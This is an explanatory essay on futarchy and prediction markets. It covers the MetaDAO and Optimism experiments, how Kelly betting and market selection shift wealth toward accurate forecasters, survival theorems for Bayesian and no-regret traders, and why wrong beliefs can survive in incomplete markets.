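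MetaDAO, which has operated on the Solana blockchain since 2023, decides on proposals using two markets in its token instead of a vote. Trades in one market stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price in the first market exceeds the average price in the second by a set margin. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026, counts 22 organisations governed by decision markets, with $50.5 million between them.

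That is an average of about $2.3 million each, enough to show that people will trust such markets with real money. But it measures activity, and the organisations could all have grown while making poor choices. A rising token price would not show that they chose well either, because tokens tend to rise and fall with the whole cryptocurrency market, and nobody sees the price that would have followed the opposite decision.

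Maximising the token price is also a narrower goal than maximising Hanson's welfare measure. Strnad says that for an organisation with economic aims, the right decision is arguably the one that maximises the token price, because the price can reflect things such as the value people place on taking part. But the price reflects only things that buyers of the token will pay for. Suppose a proposal to raise fees would add $1 million to the value of the tokens and cost users $3 million. The market will approve it unless the users hold tokens or are likely to leave.

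MetaDAO's markets also settle differently from those in Hanson's scheme, where contracts eventually pay out according to an official statistic. Someone who buys MetaDAO's token in the market whose trades stand owns the token, and she profits if later buyers pay more for it. If traders all overrate a proposal for the same reason, the price never has to match an outside measure on a set date.

### The Optimism grants contest

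The most informative comparison so far comes from Optimism, an organisation that supports a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain. In 2025 it had a futarchy and its usual grants committee choose from the same 22 projects. Each picked five to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The aim was to increase the value of users' deposits in the projects' Superchain programs between 20 March and 12 June.

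Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that, excluding 4,122 suspected bots, 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money. Nearly nine in ten of them had never taken part in Optimism's governance. The futarchy averaged each project's price over 24 hours, as Optimism had arranged with the firm running the markets, and funded the five projects with the highest forecasts.

| Project | Futarchy's rank | Forecast increase | Committee's rank |
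|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59.0 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48.0 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47.0 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44.0 million | below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

Deposits in the futarchy's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's top five. Almost all of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the committee had ranked sixth, one point behind the fifth. The futarchy also chose the worst performer among the projects either method selected. Each list had three projects that the other did not, and one different score on the committee would have changed the outcome.

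Traders expected the futarchy's five projects to gain about $239 million in total, but the projects gained only about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, gained nothing, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits would count. The forecasts for fifth and tenth place were less than $4 million apart, so the last grant depended on differences much smaller than the forecasting errors. There is little sign that traders could tell which of these projects would gain more, although a market can rank options correctly while overestimating them all.

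Optimism suspects that play money was partly to blame, because forecasters lost nothing by being wrong. It also suspects that projects may have pushed up their own forecasts to win grants. The prizes may have added to the problem. Under the rules in Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025), percentage profit counts for 75% of each person's score, which favours people who make risky bets and happen to win.

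The committee's side replied that the committee was a poor control group. Its members normally study detailed applications and negotiate with applicants, but this time, they said, members had little more than a list of names, and some left part of their ballots blank. Optimism answered that the committee had been free to run its usual process. The committee's side also pointed out that deposits measured in dollars can grow just because cryptocurrency prices rise or the dollar falls.

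Another problem is that traders forecast how much each project would grow with the grant but not without it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* quotes the question they were asked. Suppose one project would gain $40 million with the grant and $39 million without it, while another would gain $20 million with it and $5 million without it. The futarchy would fund the first, although the grant would add fifteen times as much to the second. Hanson's procedure avoids this by running a second market on what would happen if the proposal were rejected.

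Optimism later tried to estimate the grants' effect using a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. It had only 22 projects, and warned that grants to one project may have affected others. The reply had suggested that randomly chosen projects would be a better control than the committee's picks. Over enough rounds, random selection would also show how much the grants themselves add, because the funded and unfunded projects would differ only by chance.

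## Why does repeated betting move wealth to better forecasters?

Over many rounds of betting, people who forecast badly have less effect on the price, because their losses leave them less to bet with. This doesn't happen in a single contest such as Optimism's, which has no later rounds. The simplest proof that losses reduce influence over many rounds assumes Kelly betting, in which each person bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

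### Stakes, prices and wealth shares

Suppose people bet repeatedly on yes-or-no events. Trader i holds a share wᵢ of all the wealth and gives the event a probability pᵢ. As a Kelly bettor, she stakes all her wealth, with wᵢpᵢ on the event and wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) against it. All the stakes go into one pool, and the people who bet on the actual outcome divide the pool in proportion to their stakes on that outcome.

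Betting on both sides is a way of holding some money as cash, because equal numbers of contracts for and against an event always pay the same amount. In the earlier example, Ann had $300 and gave the event a probability of 0.6. She would stake $180 on the event and $120 against it. At a price of $0.50, this leaves her in the same position as buying 120 contracts for the event and keeping the rest of her money in cash.

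If the pool is 1, the stakes on the event add up to

π = Σ wᵢpᵢ

This is the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, and again it is the wealth-weighted mean belief. If the event happens, trader i's share becomes

wᵢ × pᵢ / π

and if it does not, her share becomes wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − π).

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then divides by the total across all hypotheses. Here each hypothesis is that a particular trader i is right, and her wealth share is its prior probability. The price therefore moves like the forecast of a single person who learns from evidence, even if no trader changes her mind.

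In a simulation of this, 100 equally rich traders had fixed beliefs about an event's probability, spread at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, most of the wealth belonged to traders who put its probability at about 2/3. The whole distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the distribution a Bayesian would have reached from the same 15 results.

Now take two traders with equal wealth, one who believes 0.7 and one who believes 0.5, and let the true probability be 0.7.

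| | Share of the trader who believes 0.7 | Share of the trader who believes 0.5 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0.600 |
| After one round, if the event happens | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.617 |
| After one round, if it does not | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.575 |
| After 100 rounds, if it happens in 70 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.700 |

The price affects both traders equally, so it drops out of the ratio of their wealth. Each round multiplies that ratio by 0.7/0.5 if the event happens and by 0.3/0.5 if it does not. Its logarithm therefore grows on average by the relative entropy D(0.7‖0.5), which is 0.082 nats per round, as before. After 100 rounds the typical ratio is e^8.2, about 3,700 to 1, but the worse forecaster still has about a 2% chance of being ahead.

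The same calculation works for any beliefs. As *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts, Kelly showed in 1956 that the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth depends on relative entropy, D. If the true probabilities are p, the prices are π and her beliefs are q, her log wealth grows on average by D(p‖π) − D(p‖q) per round, which is highest when q equals p.

To build wealth through repeated betting, a trader needs to size her bets sensibly as well as have accurate beliefs. If she knows that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening each round and can bet on it at a fixed price of 0.60, staking all her money every time gives her an expected gain of 17% per round, the highest of any strategy. But she has only a 3% chance of having any money left after ten rounds.

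### Which forecaster counts as better?

Kelly betting rewards accuracy as the logarithmic score measures it, and other measures can disagree. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

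The forecast is closer to the truth than the prices are by the quadratic score, which uses squared differences. But a Kelly bettor who trusts the forecast loses 28% of her money on average, because she stakes only 4% of it on the outcome that usually happens. The prices are the better forecast by the logarithmic score. A bettor whose forecast beats the prices by that score always makes a profit on average from Kelly betting, at least if there are no fees and her own trades do not move the prices.

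Gu and colleagues also mention a public leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades. Every agent on it lost money, although several forecast better than the market by standard scores. For each proper scoring rule, Gu and colleagues found a betting strategy that profits on average whenever the forecaster beats the price by that rule and the market is liquid enough. For the quadratic score, the bettor buys contracts in proportion to the difference between her forecast and the price, and in the example she would make money.

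When forecasts change before the event, it also matters who changes first. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) imagines two modellers, each with $50, forecasting a basketball game at the start of every quarter. Bob gives the home team chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%. Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the home team wins, their average scores are the same. But if they bet against each other after each update, Bob ends with $40.55 and Alice with $59.45, whoever wins the game. Bob loses money because he buys at 65% before lowering his own estimate to 50%, and later sells at 66% before raising it to 80%.

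Kets, Pennock and colleagues proved in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that if all traders are Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the one whose belief has the smallest relative entropy from the truth ends up with all the wealth, and the price converges to that trader's belief. The winner can still be a poor forecaster. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and two equally rich traders believe 0.3 and 0.8, so the opening price is 0.55. The trader who believes 0.8 wins, and the price settles at 0.80, four times as far from the truth as the opening price, because the loser's low estimate no longer offsets the winner's high one.

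### How far can the market fall behind its best trader?

Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a guarantee that does not require any true probability to exist. The log loss of a forecaster is the sum, over all rounds, of log(1/r), where r is the probability he or she gave to the outcome that occurred. Treat the price as a forecast too, and call its log loss L and trader i's log loss Lᵢ. Then for every trader

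L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the trader's share at the start.

Multiplying the gains and losses from all the rounds gives trader i a final share of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so L − Lᵢ cannot exceed log(1/wᵢ).

With 100 equally rich traders, the price's total loss is therefore at most 4.6 nats more than the best trader's, however many rounds the market runs. This holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to maximize the price's loss relative to the best trader's, and the traders can revise their beliefs as they go. Learning theorists call this excess loss relative to the best choice in hindsight "regret".

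The guarantee is weaker when the best forecaster starts with little of the wealth. If she has a millionth of it, the bound is 13.8 nats. If she knows that the chance is 0.7 and everyone else believes 0.5, she gains on them by 0.082 nats per round on average, so she would typically need about 168 rounds to own half the wealth. For most of that time, the price would barely reflect what she knows.

### Smaller and larger stakes

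Kelly betting makes wealth swing widely, so many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a gambler who does this bets as if staking the full amount with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)π, where p is the gambler's actual belief and π is the price. At a price of 0.60, a trader who believes 0.7 and stakes half the Kelly amount bets as if she believed 0.65. The price is then an average of the traders' beliefs, each weighted by the trader's wealth times her fraction, and wealth moves more slowly. If both traders in the earlier table halved their stakes, their shares of wealth would at first separate about half as fast.

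Smaller stakes can also change who survives. If the earlier traders, who believe 0.3 and 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6, both stake half the Kelly amount, neither is ever eliminated. Once the second trader owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.80, and the first trader bets as if he believed 0.55. That is much nearer the truth than the price is, so his share tends to grow again.

In simulations by Kets and colleagues, two traders who each staked 1% of the Kelly amount both survived, and the average price was 0.60, the true probability. They suggested that average prices are generally accurate when inaccurate traders survive. In *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) corrected this by solving the two-trader case exactly. Both traders survive only if their beliefs lie on either side of the true probability and the less accurate trader stakes a small enough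 fraction. Even then, the average price usually differs from the true probability, and the price keeps fluctuating. In the later published version, they report that the average price is still more accurate than either trader's belief, as measured by relative entropy.

With larger stakes, luck can determine which trader wins. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Betting, Selection, and Luck*, found that with some ways of sizing bets, either trader may end up with everything, depending on the order of wins and losses. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.5, two traders believe it is 0.3 and 0.7, and both are half as averse to risk as a Kelly bettor. If the second trader gets far ahead, the price approaches 0.70, and the first bets as heavily against the event as a Kelly bettor who believes its probability is 0.07. He then loses what he has left. The same would happen to the second trader if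 the first got far ahead.

### Votes weighted by competence

Even in a single round, Kelly betting gives better-informed people more influence. In *Condorcet Markets*, Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) compare markets and votes as ways to choose between two answers, A and B, that are equally likely to be right. Each person sees a private clue that points to the right answer with probability q, and knows their own q. If everyone has the same wealth, the Kelly price of A is the average belief in A. They prove that this price is above 0.50 exactly when A would win a vote in which each person's weight is q − 0.5.

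In one example, five people have clues with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Only the first and last clues point to A, so an ordinary majority vote chooses B. The five people's probabilities for A are 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.52, so the market chooses A. This is the right choice given all the clues, but the market price of 0.52 is well below the probability of 0.72 that Bayes' rule gives A when the clues are combined.

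The best weights are log(q/(1 − q)), which give very reliable people even more influence. If four people have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the most reliable person's clue points to A, the Kelly price is exactly 0.50, but A wins a vote that uses the best weights. Airiau and colleagues designed a tax on payouts that brings the market's choice into line with the result of this vote as the tax increases.

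People reveal how competent they think they are by how much they stake, so nobody has to measure their competence. This gives an overconfident person too much influence at first. If she thinks her clues are 90% reliable when they are 60% reliable, her weight is four times what it should be. Repeated betting corrects this. After ten rounds, she would typically have about 1/22 as much money as someone with equally good clues who knew their real reliability.

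### A test with language models

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested these predictions on copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.8. Qian pre-registered the test by publicly recording the predictions and permitted errors before the runs. Three fair coin tosses defined eight possible states of the world, and each agent received a signal about one or two of the tosses. Under the theory's betting rule, each agent spreads its wealth over the eight states in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, and the agents that bet on the true state divide the pool.

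An agent's information is the relative entropy between its probabilities after and before the signal, averaged over signals. The theory predicts that the gap between two agents' average log growth per round equals the gap in their information. To check this, Qian asked agents for their probabilities and calculated what bets in those proportions would have earned. The largest difference between the predicted and measured growth gaps was 0.0457 nats, just within the 0.05 limit.

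This test provides weak support. The equality follows from algebra whenever the agents' probabilities are correct, so the test could only reveal mistakes in the agents' reasoning. The agents within each set-up also had equally informative signals, so the predicted gap was zero for ten of the twelve pairs. For the other two, the gap was only about 0.085 nats, and it arose because one agent was too cautious about one of its signals.

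A live market was more informative because its three agents had signals of different quality and chose their own bets. They observed the same coin toss through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% or 25% of the time, so their signals carried 0.693, 0.368 and 0.131 nats of information. The best-informed agent's log wealth should therefore grow by 0.325 more per round than the second-best-informed agent's, which would leave the first agent about 440,000 times as rich as the second after 40 rounds.

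Qian ran the 40 rounds five times, and the best-informed agent finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth every time. The abstract gives the number of such runs as four, but the main text and the list of final shares both show five. Four is the number of runs in which all three agents finished in the predicted order. In the fifth, the other two tied at zero. If an agent with an unreliable sensor bet in proportion to its probabilities, it would never reach zero, because it would always have some wealth staked on the true state. The results therefore confirmed which agent would win, but not that the agents bet in proportion to their probabilities.

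Another check failed because two agents with identical signals finished with equal wealth, to within 10%, in only two of five runs, when the check required at least four. In two other runs their wealth was divided 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5, and Qian could not score the remaining run because in one round nobody had bet on the true state. Equal information guarantees equal wealth only if the agents also bet alike. Qian explains that these agents staked everything on single guesses, so one bet that happened to differ could separate their wealth permanently.

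### What the result assumes

The convergence proof assumes many independent bets with the same true probability. A hundred contracts that all depend on one election provide little more evidence about a trader than a single contract. The log-loss bound does not need independence, but both results assume that traders reinvest everything, that nobody adds money and that the exchange takes no fee. If bad forecasters can top up their accounts from their salaries, wealth shares will partly reflect salaries. Both results also assume that traders take the price as given, but a rich trader might bet less to avoid moving it.

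Finally, bets must not affect outcomes, but in a futarchy they do. A futarchy also refunds bets on rejected policies, which weakens selection because someone who is consistently wrong about those policies keeps all her money, and therefore her influence on the next decision.

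## Which traders survive in a complete market?

The Kelly bettors in the last section staked everything they owned in every round. Most people also spend some of their money, and how much they save affects how rich they become. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, Kelly bettors end up with all the wealth. But if nobody bets that way, the winner may not be the best forecaster.

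Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that when equally patient traders choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one where no change could make somebody better off, in their own judgment, without making somebody else worse off.

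### People who save and trade

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) presents a simple version of the model. A fixed number of people live forever. In each period the world is in one of several states, whose probabilities are fixed and don't depend on past states. People receive incomes that may depend on the state, and trade contracts that each pay one unit of consumption if a particular state occurs next. The market is complete because there is a contract for every state.

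A trader has a utility function u, a discount factor β and a belief about how likely each state is. She chooses the affordable plan with the highest expected value of

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

where cₜ is her consumption in period t.

Suppose Freya and Gil farm opposite sides of a valley and together harvest 100 tonnes of grain every year. Most of it grows on her land in wet years and on his in dry years. Each year has a 0.7 chance of being wet. Freya believes this, but Gil believes the chance is 0.5. They are equally patient, start with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility.

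### The condition on a Pareto-optimal allocation

In a complete market, trade leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation. Such an allocation maximises a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. People who start with more wealth have larger weights.

Take any history h, such as "wet, wet, dry", that ends in period t. Let αᵢ be person i's weight and Pᵢ(h) the probability that i gave to the whole history at the start. Then

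αᵢ × βᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(h) × uᵢ′(cᵢ)

must be the same for everyone. The last term is i's marginal utility, the benefit of a little more consumption, which falls as consumption rises. If the product were larger for Freya than for Gil, moving some grain from him to her in that history would increase the weighted sum, so the allocation would not be optimal.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c. Freya gave two wet years a probability of 0.49 and Gil gave them 0.25, so after two wet years they divide the harvest 49 to 25. She gets about 66 tonnes and he gets 34. After two dry years they divide it 9 to 25, and she gets about 26 tonnes. Each has sold claims on the histories that the other thinks more likely.

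This requires a complete market, because people who cannot bet on a disagreement may be unable to reach such an allocation. Marginal utility also has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, so that everyone consumes something in every history and the condition holds as an equality. Finally, everyone must assign positive probability to anything that can happen. A trader who thought dry years impossible would sell all her claims on them, and the first dry year would ruin her.

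The condition does not mention prices, so it also applies to a group that divides its resources efficiently by agreement.

### The survival index

Dividing Gil's condition by Freya's gives

u′(Gil's consumption) / u′(Freya's consumption) = (α_F/α_G) × (β_F/β_G)ᵗ × P_F(h)/P_G(h)

where F stands for Freya and G for Gil. Their discount factors are equal and cancel. The logarithm of the last ratio grows on average by the relative entropy D(0.7‖0.5), or 0.082 nats a year, so the right-hand side eventually exceeds any limit. But Freya can never consume more than 100 tonnes, so her marginal utility cannot fall below its value at 100. The left-hand side can therefore grow without limit only if Gil's marginal utility does, which means that his consumption tends to zero.

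This step of the proof requires bounded total resources. If harvests grew without limit, Freya's marginal utility could also tend to zero, and the outcome could depend on the utility functions.

For any two traders i and j, the logarithm of i's marginal utility divided by j's grows on average by sⱼ − sᵢ per period, where

sᵢ = log βᵢ − D(p‖qᵢ)

Here p is the true distribution and qᵢ is trader i's belief. Blume and Easley call s the survival index. Actual growth also depends on luck, but by the law of large numbers luck's average effect per period tends to zero. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market therefore vanishes. If the chance of each state depends on the previous state, as when wet years tend to come in runs, the index uses the average relative entropy over the possible previous states.

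If one trader has the highest index and total resources are constant, prices converge to that trader's beliefs. If harvests varied, a contract that paid in lean years would cost more than the probability of a lean year, because everyone would value grain more then.

The index depends on patience as well as accuracy. Gil's mistake lowers his index as much as reducing his discount factor from 0.98 to about 0.90 would, so a patient trader with wrong beliefs can drive out an impatient one with correct beliefs. The utility function is not part of the index and affects only how fast a losing trader's consumption shrinks toward zero. The table shows Gil's consumption if 70% of years are wet, first with logarithmic utility and then if both farmers are more risk-averse, with marginal utility 1/c².

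| Years | Gil's consumption, logarithmic utility | Gil's consumption, more risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 10 | 30.5 tonnes | 39.9 tonnes |
| 50 | 1.6 tonnes | 11.3 tonnes |
| 100 | 0.03 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes |

More risk-averse people make smaller bets, so Gil loses his grain more slowly.

The number of traders also has to be finite. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) studies a market with a continuum of traders, an idealisation of a very large crowd. In that market, attitudes to risk affect survival, and lucky traders with wrong beliefs can do better than skilled ones. Prices still become efficient, even when the accurate traders do not survive.

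### When traders tie

Suppose the true chance of a wet year is 0.5 and two equally patient traders believe it is 0.3 and 0.7. They have the same index, so neither gains on the other on average. In the last section, one of two such traders could permanently end up with everything by luck if both reinvested all their wealth and were less risk-averse than Kelly bettors. This can't happen in a complete market where people choose their savings. Each trader sometimes consumes almost everything and sometimes almost nothing, and the price keeps swinging between roughly 0.30 and 0.70.

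With four or more states, a trader can have the highest index and still vanish. Suppose a trader with correct beliefs ties with several more patient traders whose mistakes lie on all sides of the truth. Whenever some outcomes happen more often than their probabilities predict, one of the other traders has overrated those outcomes and does better than her. She keeps a noticeable share only while the count of every outcome stays close to what the true probabilities predict. Blume and Easley show that with four or more states the counts eventually move away from these predictions and never return, so she vanishes. With two or three states the counts keep returning, so she survives, although the fraction of the time in which she has a noticeable share tends to zero.

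### Traders who learn

People usually have to learn the probabilities. Suppose Gil starts with ten models, each giving a different chance of a wet year, thinks them equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. The probability he gives to any history is the average of its probabilities under the ten models. If one model is correct, this average is at least a tenth of the history's true probability. If Gil and a rival who knew the truth from the start both have logarithmic utility, are equally patient and begin with the same wealth, the rival can never become more than ten times as rich as Gil, so Gil survives.

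A finite list may easily omit the true chance, so a more cautious trader might spread her prior evenly over every chance between 0 and 1. She will learn the true chance, but her prior gives that exact value no positive weight, so the argument for Gil's survival does not apply to her. If 70% of years are wet, a rival who knew the true chance from the start will typically be about 9 times as rich as she is after 100 years and 87 times as rich after 10,000.

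In general, a Bayesian loses about ½ log t nats over t periods for each number he has to estimate in this way. Blume and Easley conclude that, among equally patient Bayesians who all allow for the truth, those with more numbers to estimate vanish. Suppose, for example, that years can be dry, mild or wet. One trader assumes that dry and mild years are equally likely, so he has one number to estimate, while another estimates two. If the assumption is correct, both learn the true probabilities, but the first learns faster and ends up with everything.

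This kind of selection is slow. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of the two traders' wealth grows roughly as the square root of time, so a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as long. Relying on the simpler model is also risky. If dry and mild years are not quite equally likely, the trader who assumed they were loses a fixed amount of log wealth per year on average and vanishes instead of the other trader.

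### Regret and survival

Computer scientists have developed betting methods that need no prior and make no assumptions about how outcomes arise. They judge a method by its regret, which here is the log wealth of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the method's own log wealth. A method is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

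Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, studied markets in which users of these methods trade against Bayesians. Their traders maximise the expected growth of their wealth, but the results are the same for people who consume, if they have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors. The best strategy in hindsight is the same for every trader, so it cancels when two traders are compared:

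log(i's wealth / j's wealth) = j's regret − i's regret + a constant

The constant is the logarithm of the ratio of their initial wealth. The equation holds after any number of rounds, and it implies that a trader survives if and only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. Easley and colleagues define survival more strictly than Blume and Easley do. They require a trader's share to stay above some positive level, so the tied traders who believed 0.3 and 0.7 would not count as survivors.

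Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best strategy in hindsight fits the frequencies that actually occurred. With S possible outcomes, her expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2 nats, which is half a nat for a yes-or-no event. A Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth does worse than her by at most the logarithm of one over the prior weight he gave the truth, which is 2.3 nats for Gil.

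The best no-regret methods guarantee that regret grows no faster than a multiple of log T. This is excellent by the usual standard, but a trader whose regret actually grows like log T vanishes in competition with such a Bayesian. The multiple also matters. If two traders start with equal wealth and have regrets of log T and 2 log T, the first is 1,000 times as rich as the second after 1,000 rounds. These guarantees cover the worst case, though, and actual regret can be lower. In one simulation, two traders used the same no-regret method, one with a list of three models and the other with a list of four. The guarantee was weaker for the longer list, but the two traders did about equally well in the long run.

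### How Bayesians fail

A Bayesian trader whose candidate models exclude the true one settles on the candidate with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. She then loses a fixed amount per round on average, so she vanishes when competing with any no-regret learner. Easley and colleagues simulated a million rounds in which an event's true probability was 0.7 and a Bayesian considered only 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. After settling on 0.8, she lost an average of 0.028 nats per round relative to the truth. She held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but her rival held nearly all of it during the last 500,000. The rival used a no-regret method but also had 0.7 among its candidates, so the simulation doesn't isolate the method's contribution to its success.

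Small mistakes can take a very long time to matter. A trader whose probabilities are wrong by one percentage point may lose as little as 0.0002 nats per round. A rival who knows the truth then needs about 5,000 rounds to get one nat ahead of her. A rival whose regret grows as √T would need about 25 million rounds to catch up with her, which is 100,000 years at one round per trading day.

Easley and colleagues also proved that a Bayesian who updates carelessly can fail even if the truth is on her list. In each round, their careless trader gives slightly too much weight to either the new observation or her previous beliefs, with equal probability. The errors average zero, but old evidence still gradually loses weight, because multiplying its weight once by 1.01 and once by 0.99 leaves 0.9999 of it. Her beliefs therefore never settle, and her regret grows in proportion to T. With errors of 1%,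 though, an observation typically takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight, so her beliefs would seldom be far wrong and her regret could grow extremely slowly.

They propose two safer methods, one of which is for a world that may change. Suppose an event's chance is 3/4 for 2,000 rounds and then drops to 1/4, and a Bayesian has both numbers on her list. By then she has so much evidence for 3/4 that she will typically need another 2,000 rounds to change her mind. With the safer method, she adds 1/t² to the weight of every model after round t, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weight of the 1/4 model never falls below about one in eight million during the first 2,000 rounds, so she needs only about 29 rounds to recover. The additions shrink so quickly that, with high probability, her regret stays bounded if the chance never changes. If it changes a fixed number of times,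 her regret relative to someone who knew about the changes in advance grows only as log T.

The other method is for a trader whose list may omit the truth. She bets as a Bayesian but tracks how a no-regret method would have done. If her bets fall behind by more than a threshold, which grows slightly faster than √t, she switches to the no-regret method permanently. When the truth is on her list, the chance that she switches by mistake within T rounds is at most 1/T, and her expected regret stays bounded. When it is not, her regret is guaranteed to grow at most slightly faster than √T. That is much better than regret in proportion to T, but she may still not survive against someone who knows the truth.

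### What counts as accurate?

In these theorems, a trader's accuracy depends on the probability he gave to the whole sequence of outcomes so far, so it is not enough for his forecasts to approach the truth. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker 2016) gives the example of a coin that always lands heads and a trader who, in round t, gives heads a probability of 1 − 1/t. From round 2 to round T, these probabilities multiply to 1/T. With logarithmic utility, after 1,000 rounds he would have about a thousandth as much wealth as an equally patient rival who knew the coin always lands heads and had the same wealth before round 2. If his error in round t were 1/t² instead, the product would approach 1/2 and he would survive. His forecasts converge to the truth in both cases, but his errors have a finite sum only in the second.

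Sandroni's definition of accurate prediction makes this distinction by requiring a trader's probabilities to approach the true ones for all future events together, including events that take forever to settle. The trader with errors of 1/t fails this test because he always gives zero probability to the coin landing heads in every remaining round. Sandroni proved that if everyone is equally patient and at least one trader passes the test, exactly those who pass it survive. Beker cites a case from his work with Emilio Espino in which a trader who never learns survives even though another trader learns, so the existing theorems do not cover every kind of prior.

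If nobody passes the test, comparing traders two at a time can give the wrong answer. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, imagines a trader who always copies whichever of two others has done better so far. Those two are equally inaccurate, and the lead keeps passing between them forever. The copier switches only after the new leader has overtaken the old one, so during every change of lead he is copying the trader who is doing worse. These losses add up, and he vanishes.

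Massari's condition for survival compares each trader with a Bayesian whose prior gives some weight to every trader's beliefs. He proved that, when discount factors are equal, a trader vanishes if and only if the probability the trader gave to the actual history becomes negligible relative to the Bayesian's. The problem with pairwise comparisons had already affected one of Blume and Easley's 2006 theorems, which covered traders who learn and differ in patience. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample to it. The survival index for traders with fixed beliefs does not depend on that theorem.

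## Which market conditions let wrong beliefs survive?

The theorem that accurate traders drive out inaccurate ones assumes that the market offers a contract for every possible state. Real exchanges list contracts on only some of the things people disagree about. Blume and Easley showed that selection for accurate beliefs can fail in such an incomplete market, and that traders' utility functions can then affect who survives.

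### Saving too much for the wrong reason

According to Blume and Easley, a trader with mistaken beliefs may save so much that he survives, and may even drive out a rational trader. For example, suppose Freya and Gil's valley has no contracts on the weather, so the farmers can only eat their grain or plant it. Each tonne planted yields 1.25 tonnes in a wet year and 0.8 in a dry one. As before, the chance of a wet year is 0.7, which Freya knows, while Gil believes it is 0.5. Both have a discount factor of 0.9 and marginal utility 1/c², so they are more risk-averse than people with logarithmic utility.

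People this risk-averse save more when they expect poor harvests. If R is the yield per tonne, the best fraction to plant is

√(0.9 × E[1/R])

which is 91.7% for Freya and 96.0% for Gil. The weather affects both equally, so Gil's stock grows by 4.7% a year relative to hers, in wet years and dry ones. If they start with equal stocks, he has about ten times as much grain after 50 years, and her share eventually tends to zero. This doesn't mean that Gil is better off by his own standards. He eats less in the early years than he would choose to if he knew the true chance of rain.

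If Gil and Freya could also bet on the weather, Gil would lose those bets, and his consumption would fall by about 4% a year relative to hers. With logarithmic utility and no bets, both would plant 90% whatever they believed, so Gil's mistake would never reduce his share. If traders were less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, optimists would save the most. The kind of mistake that helps a trader survive therefore depends on the utility function.

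### Beliefs that no trade can test

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that incomplete markets let a wide range of wrong beliefs survive, whatever the traders' discount factors. At the market price, a trader must be content with the amount of each asset she holds, so her beliefs must satisfy one equation per asset. Only one set of beliefs solves these equations if there are as many independent assets as states, but many do if there are fewer assets.

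Suppose years can be wet, mild or dry, and people can trade only a bond and a rainfall contract that pays $2 in a wet year, $1 in a mild one and nothing in a dry one. A trader who consumes the same amount in all three cases values the contract at its expected payoff, apart from discounting. That is $1 whether she gives wet, mild and dry years probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 or 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. She makes the same trades either way, so even a large, permanent error about the probability of mild years would not lose her any money or affect whether she survives.

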